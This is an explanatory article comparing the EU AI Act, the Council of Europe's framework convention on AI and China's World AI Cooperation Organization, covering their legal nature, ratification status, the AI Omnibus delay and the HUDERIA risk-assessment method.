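# The EU AI Act, the Council of Europe AI convention and China's World AI Cooperation Organization compared

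## Three kinds of instrument and how each came about

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a European Union law that sets conditions for selling and using AI systems in the EU. The Council of Europe's framework convention on artificial intelligence is a treaty whose members promise to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organization with headquarters in Shanghai. China proposed it in 2025, and a first group of 29 countries signed its founding treaty, the WAICO agreement, in July 2026.

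The three legal instruments differ so much in kind that comparing their contents makes little sense until it is clear whom each one binds and what it requires them to do.

### Whom each instrument binds

An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, without national parliaments having to turn it into national law. Regulators and courts can therefore hold firms and public authorities to account for breaking it. A directive, the EU's other main type of law, sets a result that each state must legislate to achieve. The European Parliament adopts regulations together with the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers normally vote by qualified majority, so a regulation can pass without every government's consent. An outvoted government is still bound by the regulation, having consented to this way of making law when it ratified the EU treaties.

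A convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that agree to it. A framework convention sets out principles and general obligations and leaves the detail to each state or to later agreements. In the UN's 1992 climate convention, for example, states agreed to a goal and a process, and the targets came later, in Kyoto and Paris. The Convention on AI similarly lets states choose how to meet their obligations. Signatories can adopt new measures or maintain existing ones, whether legislative, administrative or other, according to *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. A state whose existing laws already meet its obligations could in principle leave them unchanged.

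Like the constitution of the World Health Organization, the WAICO agreement mainly creates an organization, with a purpose, a seat, members and a way of taking decisions. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, explains that under Article 7 WAICO's Council decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus has failed, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A founding treaty can also impose heavy duties on members, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did by banning a class of weapon in the same text that created an organization. The summary of the WAICO agreement in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers the organization's legal character, aims, principles and seat, but includes no rules for the people who build or use AI.

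Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants. The AI Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, so it places duties on both the company that developed the software (the provider) and the employer (the deployer), though the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, has postponed those duties. A state bound by the Convention would have to address the risk to the applicants' rights, but could do so through a new AI statute, existing discrimination law or new instructions to a labour inspectorate. The employer would deal only with national law. Membership of WAICO would not directly affect the employer or the applicants, though their country might gain training, access to computing power and a vote in WAICO's Council.

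### The Council of Europe is not the EU

The Council of Europe is an international organization separate from the EU, founded in 1949 to safeguard human rights and based in Strasbourg. Its 46 members include all 27 EU states and 19 other countries, among them the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. The European Court of Human Rights is its court. The Council drafts treaties that states can choose to join, but it cannot pass laws that bind companies in the way the EU can. It is easily confused with two EU institutions, the European Council, where heads of state and government meet, and the Council of the EU, which votes on legislation.

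A state that joins the Convention takes on the Convention's obligations and none of the AI Act's. On the day the EU signed, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, wrote that "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", as De La Feld reported in *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted* (2024). That was wrong, though she had something of a point, since the EU took part in the treaty and both texts work from an assessment of risk. The two come from different organizations. Canada, for example, can sign the Convention without changing its relation to EU law, while a Canadian firm that sells AI systems in the EU comes under the AI Act whether or not Canada signs.

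### Signature, ratification and entry into force

An EU regulation needs no signatures from member governments. It enters into force on a date set in its text, and its duties may begin later, in stages. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but some of its duties have not yet begun.

Treaties take longer to bind anyone, and they do so in steps. A state that signs a treaty endorses the text and indicates that it intends to join, but it does not yet have to do what the treaty requires. Under the general law of treaties, set down in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and even that duty ends if it makes clear that it will not join. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, and it normally follows approval by a parliament or government under the country's own rules.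 Some states call this step "acceptance" or "approval", and a state that never signed can often join later by "accession". The treaty enters into force, and so binds the states that have consented, when a condition set in its text is met, usually a minimum number of ratifications. A state may therefore ratify a treaty and not be bound by it for years because too few others have ratified.

The Dutch government's treaty database lists signature, ratification and entry into force separately. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025 and gives no later dates for either. The EU signed on 5 September 2024 and ratified on 15 May 2026, during a session of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The EU's entry-into-force date is blank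 even though it has ratified, which indicates that the Convention is not yet binding.

The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. If these conditions were met on 10 January, for instance, the three months would end on 10 April and the Convention would bind its parties from 1 May. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Since 2024, journalists and officials have called the Convention the first legally binding treaty on AI. That correctly describes the type of text, but the Convention did not yet oblige any government to carry out its terms on the day it opened for signature.

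WAICO's threshold is lower. Magliveras notes that under Article 15 the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, from any signatories. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, but China did not consent to be bound until 6 November, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, voted to ratify. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces the decision, a single sentence approving the agreement.

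Russia's government instead adopted a decree "accepting" the agreement, as Kazakov (2026) reported on 18 November in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. The decree instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. This step has legal effect because approval at home is an internal matter, and a state establishes its consent internationally by formally notifying the treaty's other parties, or whoever keeps its records for them.

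A threshold of three lets an organization start quickly, but Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin work with three members while nobody knows when the other 26 original signatories will ratify. The threshold also means that July 2026 reports of WAICO's founding need to be read with care, because only a signed text existed then. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) appeared on the day of the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) appeared a day later. On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was still describing the organization as in preparation and said China would help put it into operation, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

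### From the first committee to the Shanghai signing

The work that led to the Convention began first. In 2019 the Council of Europe asked an ad hoc committee to find out whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The committee was still at work when the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Commission's reasons included rights and safety as well as trade. It argued that if each member state wrote its own AI rules, a product that was legal in one country might be illegal in another, and the EU's single market would split.

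In 2022 the Council of Europe replaced the feasibility group with a Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which drafted and negotiated the treaty. De La Feld lists eleven non-member states that took part alongside the 46 members, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, Israel, Mexico, Argentina, Uruguay and the Holy See. Companies, civil society groups and academics were observers. Such a varied group could more easily agree on principles than on detailed rules, which helps to explain the treaty's form. The preamble (Council of Europe, 2024) refers to extending cooperation to other states, and the treaty is open to countries outside Europe.

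The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no dedicated rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Parliament and the member governments added those rules during the negotiations, as ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made such models familiar to the public.

China's part in the sequence began in October 2023, when President Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles with no institution attached. At the launch of WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the organization a "natural development" of the initiative, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency.

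The two European texts were adopted within days of each other in May 2024. The European Parliament had voted for the AI Act on 13 March. On 17 May the Council of Europe adopted the Convention, which CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes as covering AI systems from design to decommissioning. The Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. The Convention opened for signature on 5 September at a ministerial conference in Vilnius, where Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed it.

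China turned its principles into a plan for an organization nearly a year later, when Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. The state broadcaster CGTN later presented the plan as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide". Shanghai was still only the tentative choice for the organization's seat at that point. By the time of the signing, the plan had become a treaty with a list of objectives. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, names wider cooperation in line with the UN Charter, better access to AI technologies and services, and safe and ethical AI.

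The signing took place on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference. Those who signed included deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, a senior Russian presidential official and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs. Guterres attended. Xi announced the organization's establishment the next day, and Guo counted 38 founding members in November. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that some were added on 31 July, when representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam came to sign. The AI Omnibus had entered into force in the EU four days earlier.

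WAICO took ten days less than a year to go from proposal to signature. The AI Act took just over three years from proposal to adoption, and the Convention took about five from its first committee to its opening for signature in Vilnius. Political will and China's role as host surely explain some of the difference, but the type of instrument probably matters too. The AI Act had to settle what a bank or a hospital may do with an AI system, and every answer had opponents. A founding treaty can leave such questions to the organization, which may take them up later or not at all.

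In early December 2026 the position is as follows.

| Initiative | Type of instrument | Whom it binds | Aim | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | EU regulation | Firms and public authorities, directly | Safe and rights-respecting AI in one EU market | In force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages |
| The Convention | Framework convention (treaty) | States that ratify, and the EU | AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Open for signature, not yet in force |
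| WAICO | Organization with a founding treaty | States that ratify, as members | Cooperation on AI and wider access to it | Signed in July 2026, ratifications under way |

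## The EU's approach: conditions for selling and using AI in its market

The EU defends the AI Act primarily as a way to stop differing national rules from splitting its single market. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) notes in its recitals (the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law) that some governments had already begun to consider such rules. Under the regulation, a developer in Tallinn has the same duties in Lisbon as at home. In return, national governments can no longer restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. They can still adopt stricter rules in some areas, such as protecting workers or limiting police use of facial recognition, but on most matters they can neither relax the Act's requirements nor add to them.

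The legislators also hold that people and firms will adopt AI more readily if they can trust it, and that strong protection of health, safety and fundamental rights therefore helps the market grow. Many companies dispute this, and their complaints played a large part in the law's first revision.

The EU sets conditions for entering its market of about 450 million people, and it expects suppliers in places where it cannot make law, such as California and Shenzhen, to accept them rather than lose those customers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page accordingly presents the law as a way for Europe to lead globally. Suppliers can also stay away. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, though its dispute was mainly over data protection.

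### Whom the Act covers

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference separates AI from ordinary software. The definition covers a program that has learned from past data which borrowers tend to default, but not a payroll program that only applies rules its programmers wrote.

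Most duties fall on providers and deployers. The Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and any deployer based in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the EU. If a recruitment agency in Toronto ranks candidates with its own software and sends the ranking to a client in Lyon, the agency comes under the Act even though it has sold no software in Europe. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the AI Omnibus left these geographical rules in Article 2 unchanged.

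Because EU authorities cannot easily inspect offices abroad, non-EU providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they enter the market. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years and gives it to the authorities on request. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking the law must end the arrangement and inform the authorities. Before importers place a high-risk system on the market, they must verify that it has passed its assessment and that its provider has a representative.

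A company also takes on the duties of a high-risk provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, or adapts a general chatbot to screen job applications. The original supplier must then give the company documentation and explain known failures, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

The Act does not cover military, defence and national security uses, research before a product reaches the market, or people who use AI for purely personal purposes. It also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or subject to the bans or transparency duties.

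### Prohibited practices

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and it grades AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The same face-analysis software might carry no duties in a photo album, count as high-risk at a border post and be illegal in a classroom where it reads pupils' emotions. Most AI systems are in the lowest grade, where providers and deployers have only a general duty to support AI literacy, meaning their staff's understanding of the technology. This duty became lighter in July 2026. Firms previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but now they have to take measures that support it.

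Article 5 bans practices that the legislators considered unacceptable. Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Suppliers and users of AI may not manipulate people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. They may not use social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. They also may not use a profile or personality assessment alone to predict that a particular person will commit a crime.

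Several bans concern biometric data. The Act prohibits using AI to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV, or to infer people's emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits using AI to sort individuals by their biometric data to deduce their race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation.

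Live facial recognition by police in public places is illegal too, but with exceptions that took up much of the negotiation. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The member state must first pass a law permitting it, and a judge or an independent authority must authorise each operation in advance. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

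Qualifying words limit the scope of these bans. For example, the ban on crime prediction covers only assessments based "solely" on profiling or personality, so police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

The AI Omnibus added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026; European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). One covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

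Nearly any capable image generator could be made to produce such material, so the legislators had to decide when its supplier is at fault. Suppliers break the law if the system's purpose is to produce the material, as with "nudification" apps, which make a person in a photograph appear naked. Suppliers of general image generators break it only if users can obtain such images in a foreseeable and repeatable way without significant technical modification, and the supplier lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as filters, training the model to refuse, and abuse detection. Deployers break it only if they use a system for that purpose, so an accidental image does not count. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons or images that depict no identifiable person.

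The ban on use probably misses many of the people who make these images. The Act does not treat someone who uses an app for purely personal reasons as a deployer, so action against that person has to come from criminal law, while the Act deals with the app's supplier. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, defended this focus on the tools by arguing that removing content after the harm is not enough. The penalty is the Act's highest, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines on the new bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so for now suppliers have to judge for themselves which safeguards are adequate.

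### High-risk systems

The Act treats software as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the software is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, lift or toy, or is itself the product, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is when people use the software for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration and border control, the administration of justice, and elections. Lawyers often call the systems in this annex "stand-alone" because they need not be part of a physical product.

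A provider can conclude that a system within these areas poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. A tool that converts CVs to a common layout might qualify, but one that scores the applicants could not, because it profiles people, and profiling in an Annex III area always counts as high-risk. The provider makes this judgment alone, but has to write down the reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

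Before selling software that ranks job applicants, its maker will have to identify and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures chosen beforehand. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the maker must check it for bias. The software must log events automatically and come with instructions that state its accuracy and known weaknesses. The maker must also design it so that a person can understand, overrule or stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

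The maker then carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. Next it signs a declaration, registers the system and attaches the CE marking, which already appears on toys and electrical goods sold in the EU. The maker must keep the documentation for ten years and correct or withdraw a system that turns out not to comply.

The employer has duties as well. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and give them authority to act. It must keep the logs for at least six months and tell staff and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. If the system appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights, the employer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Public bodies and some private firms, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess a system's effect on fundamental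 rights before using it.

Two features make this regime less like a licensing system. Providers assess their own products for nearly all the uses in Annex III, and an outside body has a role only for some biometric systems. The Act also sets no maximum error rate for a hiring tool. Providers have to judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", at least until an authority asks to see their reasoning. Much of what the law requires in practice therefore depends on the technical standards for measuring that risk, which are late.

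### Transparency duties

Article 50 applies to systems that may pose little danger but can mislead people. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose that it is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an evidently satirical or artistic work, the disclosure can be limited so that it does not spoil the work.

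AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editors check its articles can therefore use AI heavily without telling its readers. The legislators evidently considered editorial responsibility a fair substitute for disclosure, though it doesn't tell readers how an article was written.

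These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose generators were already on sale by then had until 2 December to start marking output. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT, notes that the Commission has published guidelines and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Grading systems by use works badly for a general-purpose model. Its developer cannot know all the products other firms will build on it, and those firms cannot meet their own duties without information from the developer. Since 2 August 2025 the Act has therefore placed separate duties on the developers of these models. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, tell firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content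 used for training. Developers who release a model openly, with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its architecture, are exempt from the documentation duties but not from those on copyright and training content.

More duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act reserves this class for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, since a fault or misuse could spread through the many products built on them. Capability is hard to measure, so the legislators added a presumption that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would pass that total in under twelve days.

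A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the training-compute threshold. It needs that power because better methods can produce the same capability with less compute. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

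Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave (adversarial testing). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models and their hardware from attack. These rules apply even to models that are released openly.

The Act states these duties in a few general sentences and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, signatories commit to decide in advance which levels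 of risk they will not accept, and to report to the AI Office on each model before release. The main risks it covers are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers may rely on it to show that they comply with the Act until a European standard replaces it, and those who do not sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission answered that signatories would have a lighter administrative burden and more certainty than firms that showed compliance in other ways.

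Meta's objection has some merit, since a company that declines the Code has to guess what else will satisfy the Commission. But the Code has modest legal weight. Unlike following a European standard, following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to turn a code into a rule for everyone by approving it and giving it general validity across the EU, though the Commission can assess a code as adequate.

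### The AI Omnibus and the dispute over delay

By mid-2025 the duties on high-risk systems were a year away, and firms lacked much of what they needed to meet them. In July the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed the AI Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties.

In the Omnibus's recitals, the European Union justifies the delay. Standards and guidance were late, member states were late in setting up national authorities, and keeping the original date would have raised firms' costs without good reason. The Commission had proposed tying the start to when the standards were ready, with fixed dates as a backstop. Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates alone, which make it easier for firms to plan.

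According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about Annex I, the list of product laws that determines which products containing AI are high-risk. Parliament voted on 16 June and the member governments on 29 June. The EU published the regulation in its Official Journal on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, less than a week before the high-risk duties would have begun.

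| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans, and marking of output by generators on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
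| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems in products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties on older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus also changed some of the substantive rules. Machinery containing AI now comes mainly under the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Where another product law already gives equal protection, the Commission can limit the AI Act's overlapping requirements.

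Rights groups objected as soon as the Commission published its plans. More than a hundred organisations, including the network European Digital Rights, described the wider package of digital reforms that included the Omnibus as a rollback of fundamental rights. They see the high-risk duties as the part of the law that protects job applicants, benefit claimants and migrants from bad automated decisions, and these people must now wait sixteen months longer for that protection. Officials reply that the changes do not lower protection. The bans still apply, as do the laws on discrimination and data protection.

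Some of the criticism influenced the final text. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they exempt from the high-risk class, and to loosen the condition for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. The EU's data protection authorities opposed both ideas in January 2026. The final text keeps a shorter form of registration and allows the use of such data only where strictly necessary.

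The claim that protection is undiminished is nonetheless hard to reconcile with the rule on older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt as long as its maker does not significantly change the design, and the delay gave makers another sixteen months to release such tools. The governments that voted for the delay had also helped cause it by setting up their own authorities late.

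Other critics think the Omnibus did too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, an essay by a legal scholar (Raposo, 2026), argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. It considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only buy Brussels time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release gives a similar account of the facts but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the changes help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions and risk-based approach.

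Raposo is right that the Omnibus leaves the core requirements for risk management, data, documentation and human oversight almost unchanged. Whether that is a fault depends on why compliance costs so much. The Commission blames missing tools, above all the standards, and if it is right, the burden should fall once they are available. If the requirements themselves are too demanding, companies will ask for another delay in 2027. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk systems must comply, to publish guidance on how providers should monitor these systems after sale.

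## The Council of Europe's approach: a human rights treaty

The Council of Europe has no market to regulate, and its Convention starts from duties that governments already have rather than regulating AI as a product. A state that has joined the European Convention on Human Rights or the UN's 1966 covenant on civil and political rights must respect privacy and avoid discrimination whether a clerk or a program makes a decision. AI can still weaken these rights in practice, because people may not know that software played a part in a decision, and even its makers may be unable to explain the result. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) therefore presents the Convention as a way to make existing rights effective where governments and firms use AI, with no intention of creating new ones.

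The drafters also wanted countries with very different legal systems to be able to join. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the committee that examined the idea in 2020 saw three advantages in a framework convention: it would avoid detailed obligations that might be premature, make states more willing to bind themselves, and avoid rigid rules that could obstruct innovation. States' willingness mattered more once non-European governments joined the talks. Japan and Uruguay are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, but either can accept a principle such as accountability and apply it through its own statutes and courts.

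The treaty creates no new rights and lets each state choose its methods, which raises the question of what it adds. Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, doubts that it does much to specify what human rights law requires of AI, one of the gaps the 2020 committee wanted to fill. She sees more value in the treaty's principles. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so a general sentence about transparency could in time influence a judgment against a state.

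### Aim and definition

Under Article 1, the convention aims to make activities throughout the life of an AI system "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". States must adjust their measures to how severe and how probable the harm is. They need not pass a statute, since the drafters also accept guidance, circulars and case law. But Article 4, on human rights, imposes an obligation of result, which means that states may choose the means but the outcome must conform to their human rights obligations.

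The convention takes its definition of an AI system, in Article 2, from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies that revised the definition in November 2023. The AI Act's definition is almost the same, so the two texts cover largely the same software.

Many of the AI Act's duties depend on a company placing a system on the market or putting it into use. The Convention instead covers a system from planning and data collection to retirement, whoever is responsible at each stage, wherever it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could cause such interference, and also has exemptions for defence and national security.

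### The principles

Articles 7 to 13 set out principles that each state must apply in a way that suits its legal system. The first covers human dignity and individual autonomy. The drafters' concerns include systems that reduce people to data points or seem human in ways that interfere with dignity. They thought it particularly apt to mention autonomy because AI can imitate and manipulate people.

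The principle of transparency and oversight includes measures to identify AI-generated content. The drafters define explainability as the capacity to give reasons for a particular output, for example by listing the factors behind a refused visa, and interpretability as the ability to understand how the system works in general. They acknowledge that even a system's designers often cannot trace the exact path to a result, and that states must weigh openness against trade secrets, privacy and security. Oversight can come from a regulator, an audit or a person with authority to intervene.

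States must also ensure accountability for the harm AI does to human rights. The equality principle goes a little further than a ban on discrimination, because states undertake to adopt or maintain measures to overcome existing inequalities. A hiring system trained on a firm's past appointments may unintentionally reproduce old prejudices. The drafters list this kind of bias alongside bias from developers and from users who trust a machine too much. The privacy article requires effective safeguards for individuals and their personal data.

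The wording becomes weaker towards the end of the list. States need only take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, and these could include requirements on quality and security. For safe innovation, the treaty only calls on states to enable supervised environments for testing new systems. Similar hedges appear elsewhere. Article 4 obliges states to ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, but Article 5 only obliges them to "seek to ensure" that nobody uses it to undermine democratic institutions. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Ævarsdóttir (2024) found no reason for this difference. She also regretted that the text calls privacy and equality "principles" when other treaties already recognise them as individual rights.

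### Remedies, risk assessment and bans

The Convention's articles on remedies come closest to helping a particular person. Suppose a city refuses a woman's claim for housing benefit because its software flagged the claim as probable fraud. Article 14 requires the state to have measures ensuring that the city documents the system and its use, and that she can get enough information to contest the refusal. She must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. Article 15 adds that the procedural guarantees she already has under national and international law must be effective in her case.

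The documentation duty covers only systems that could significantly affect human rights, and the duty to provide information for a challenge covers only decisions that AI made or "substantially informed". Each state decides what those words mean. The first published draft, in June 2022, included a right to human review and a right for people to know that they were dealing with a machine. According to Stoyanova, the negotiators removed most such rights in July 2023. In the final text, states need only seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people receive notice when they interact with AI. The treaty's articles do not mention human review, though the drafters recommend it in the explanatory report.

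Article 16 requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, and continue throughout its life. They must include monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, consultation with the people affected and testing before first use. A state can sort systems into risk classes by law, as the EU has done, or leave more of the assessment to the organisations that build and use them. It can also concentrate on particular categories of system.

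The first draft had risk levels, including a level of unacceptable risk that would have led to bans. The negotiators had dropped the levels by early 2023, and their reasons are still confidential. Stoyanova argues that the lack of risk levels doesn't necessarily make the treaty weaker than the AI Act, because a provider under the Act can avoid the high-risk class if its system only performs a minor or preparatory task. The Convention's general obligations have no such exemption. She has a point about coverage, but the duties that an exempt provider avoids under the Act are much more specific than anything the Convention would impose.

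The last paragraph of Article 16 requires each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty does not list any such uses. A government that examined predictive policing and concluded in good faith that no ban was necessary would comply. Ævarsdóttir proposed stronger wording that would have required states to set up mechanisms for imposing bans, but the Council of Europe's governments kept the original text.

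### HUDERIA

States that want help with the assessments in Article 16 can use HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Both public bodies and companies can use it. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal, and the committee that had negotiated the Convention adopted the methodology in November 2024. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the methodology with the first set of practical materials, which the member governments approved in February 2026.

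The method has four elements:

1. In the context-based risk analysis (COBRA), a team describes the system and the people it may affect, examines risk factors in its design and use, maps possible harms, and decides how much further assessment the system needs.
2. In the stakeholder engagement process, the team works out whom to consult and how, and considers which viewpoints its own members lack.
3. In the risk and impact assessment, the team studies how each harm could occur and rates its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability.
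4. In the mitigation plan, the team decides how to prevent or reduce the harms, which to tackle first, and how affected people can obtain a remedy.

Teams can change the order or use only some of the elements, and should repeat the review as the system or its surroundings change.

Suppose the city that refused the housing claim had used HUDERIA before buying its fraud software. During COBRA, the team would have faced the method's "zero questions", including whether existing tools could do the job better. If it still wanted the software, it would have noted that people on low incomes are heavily exposed to errors in a benefits system. The harm would be serious because a family could lose its home after a wrongful refusal, and only partly reversible because back payments would not restore the tenancy. After consulting claimants and advice centres, the team might have decided that a caseworker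 must check every refusal and that payments should continue during an appeal.

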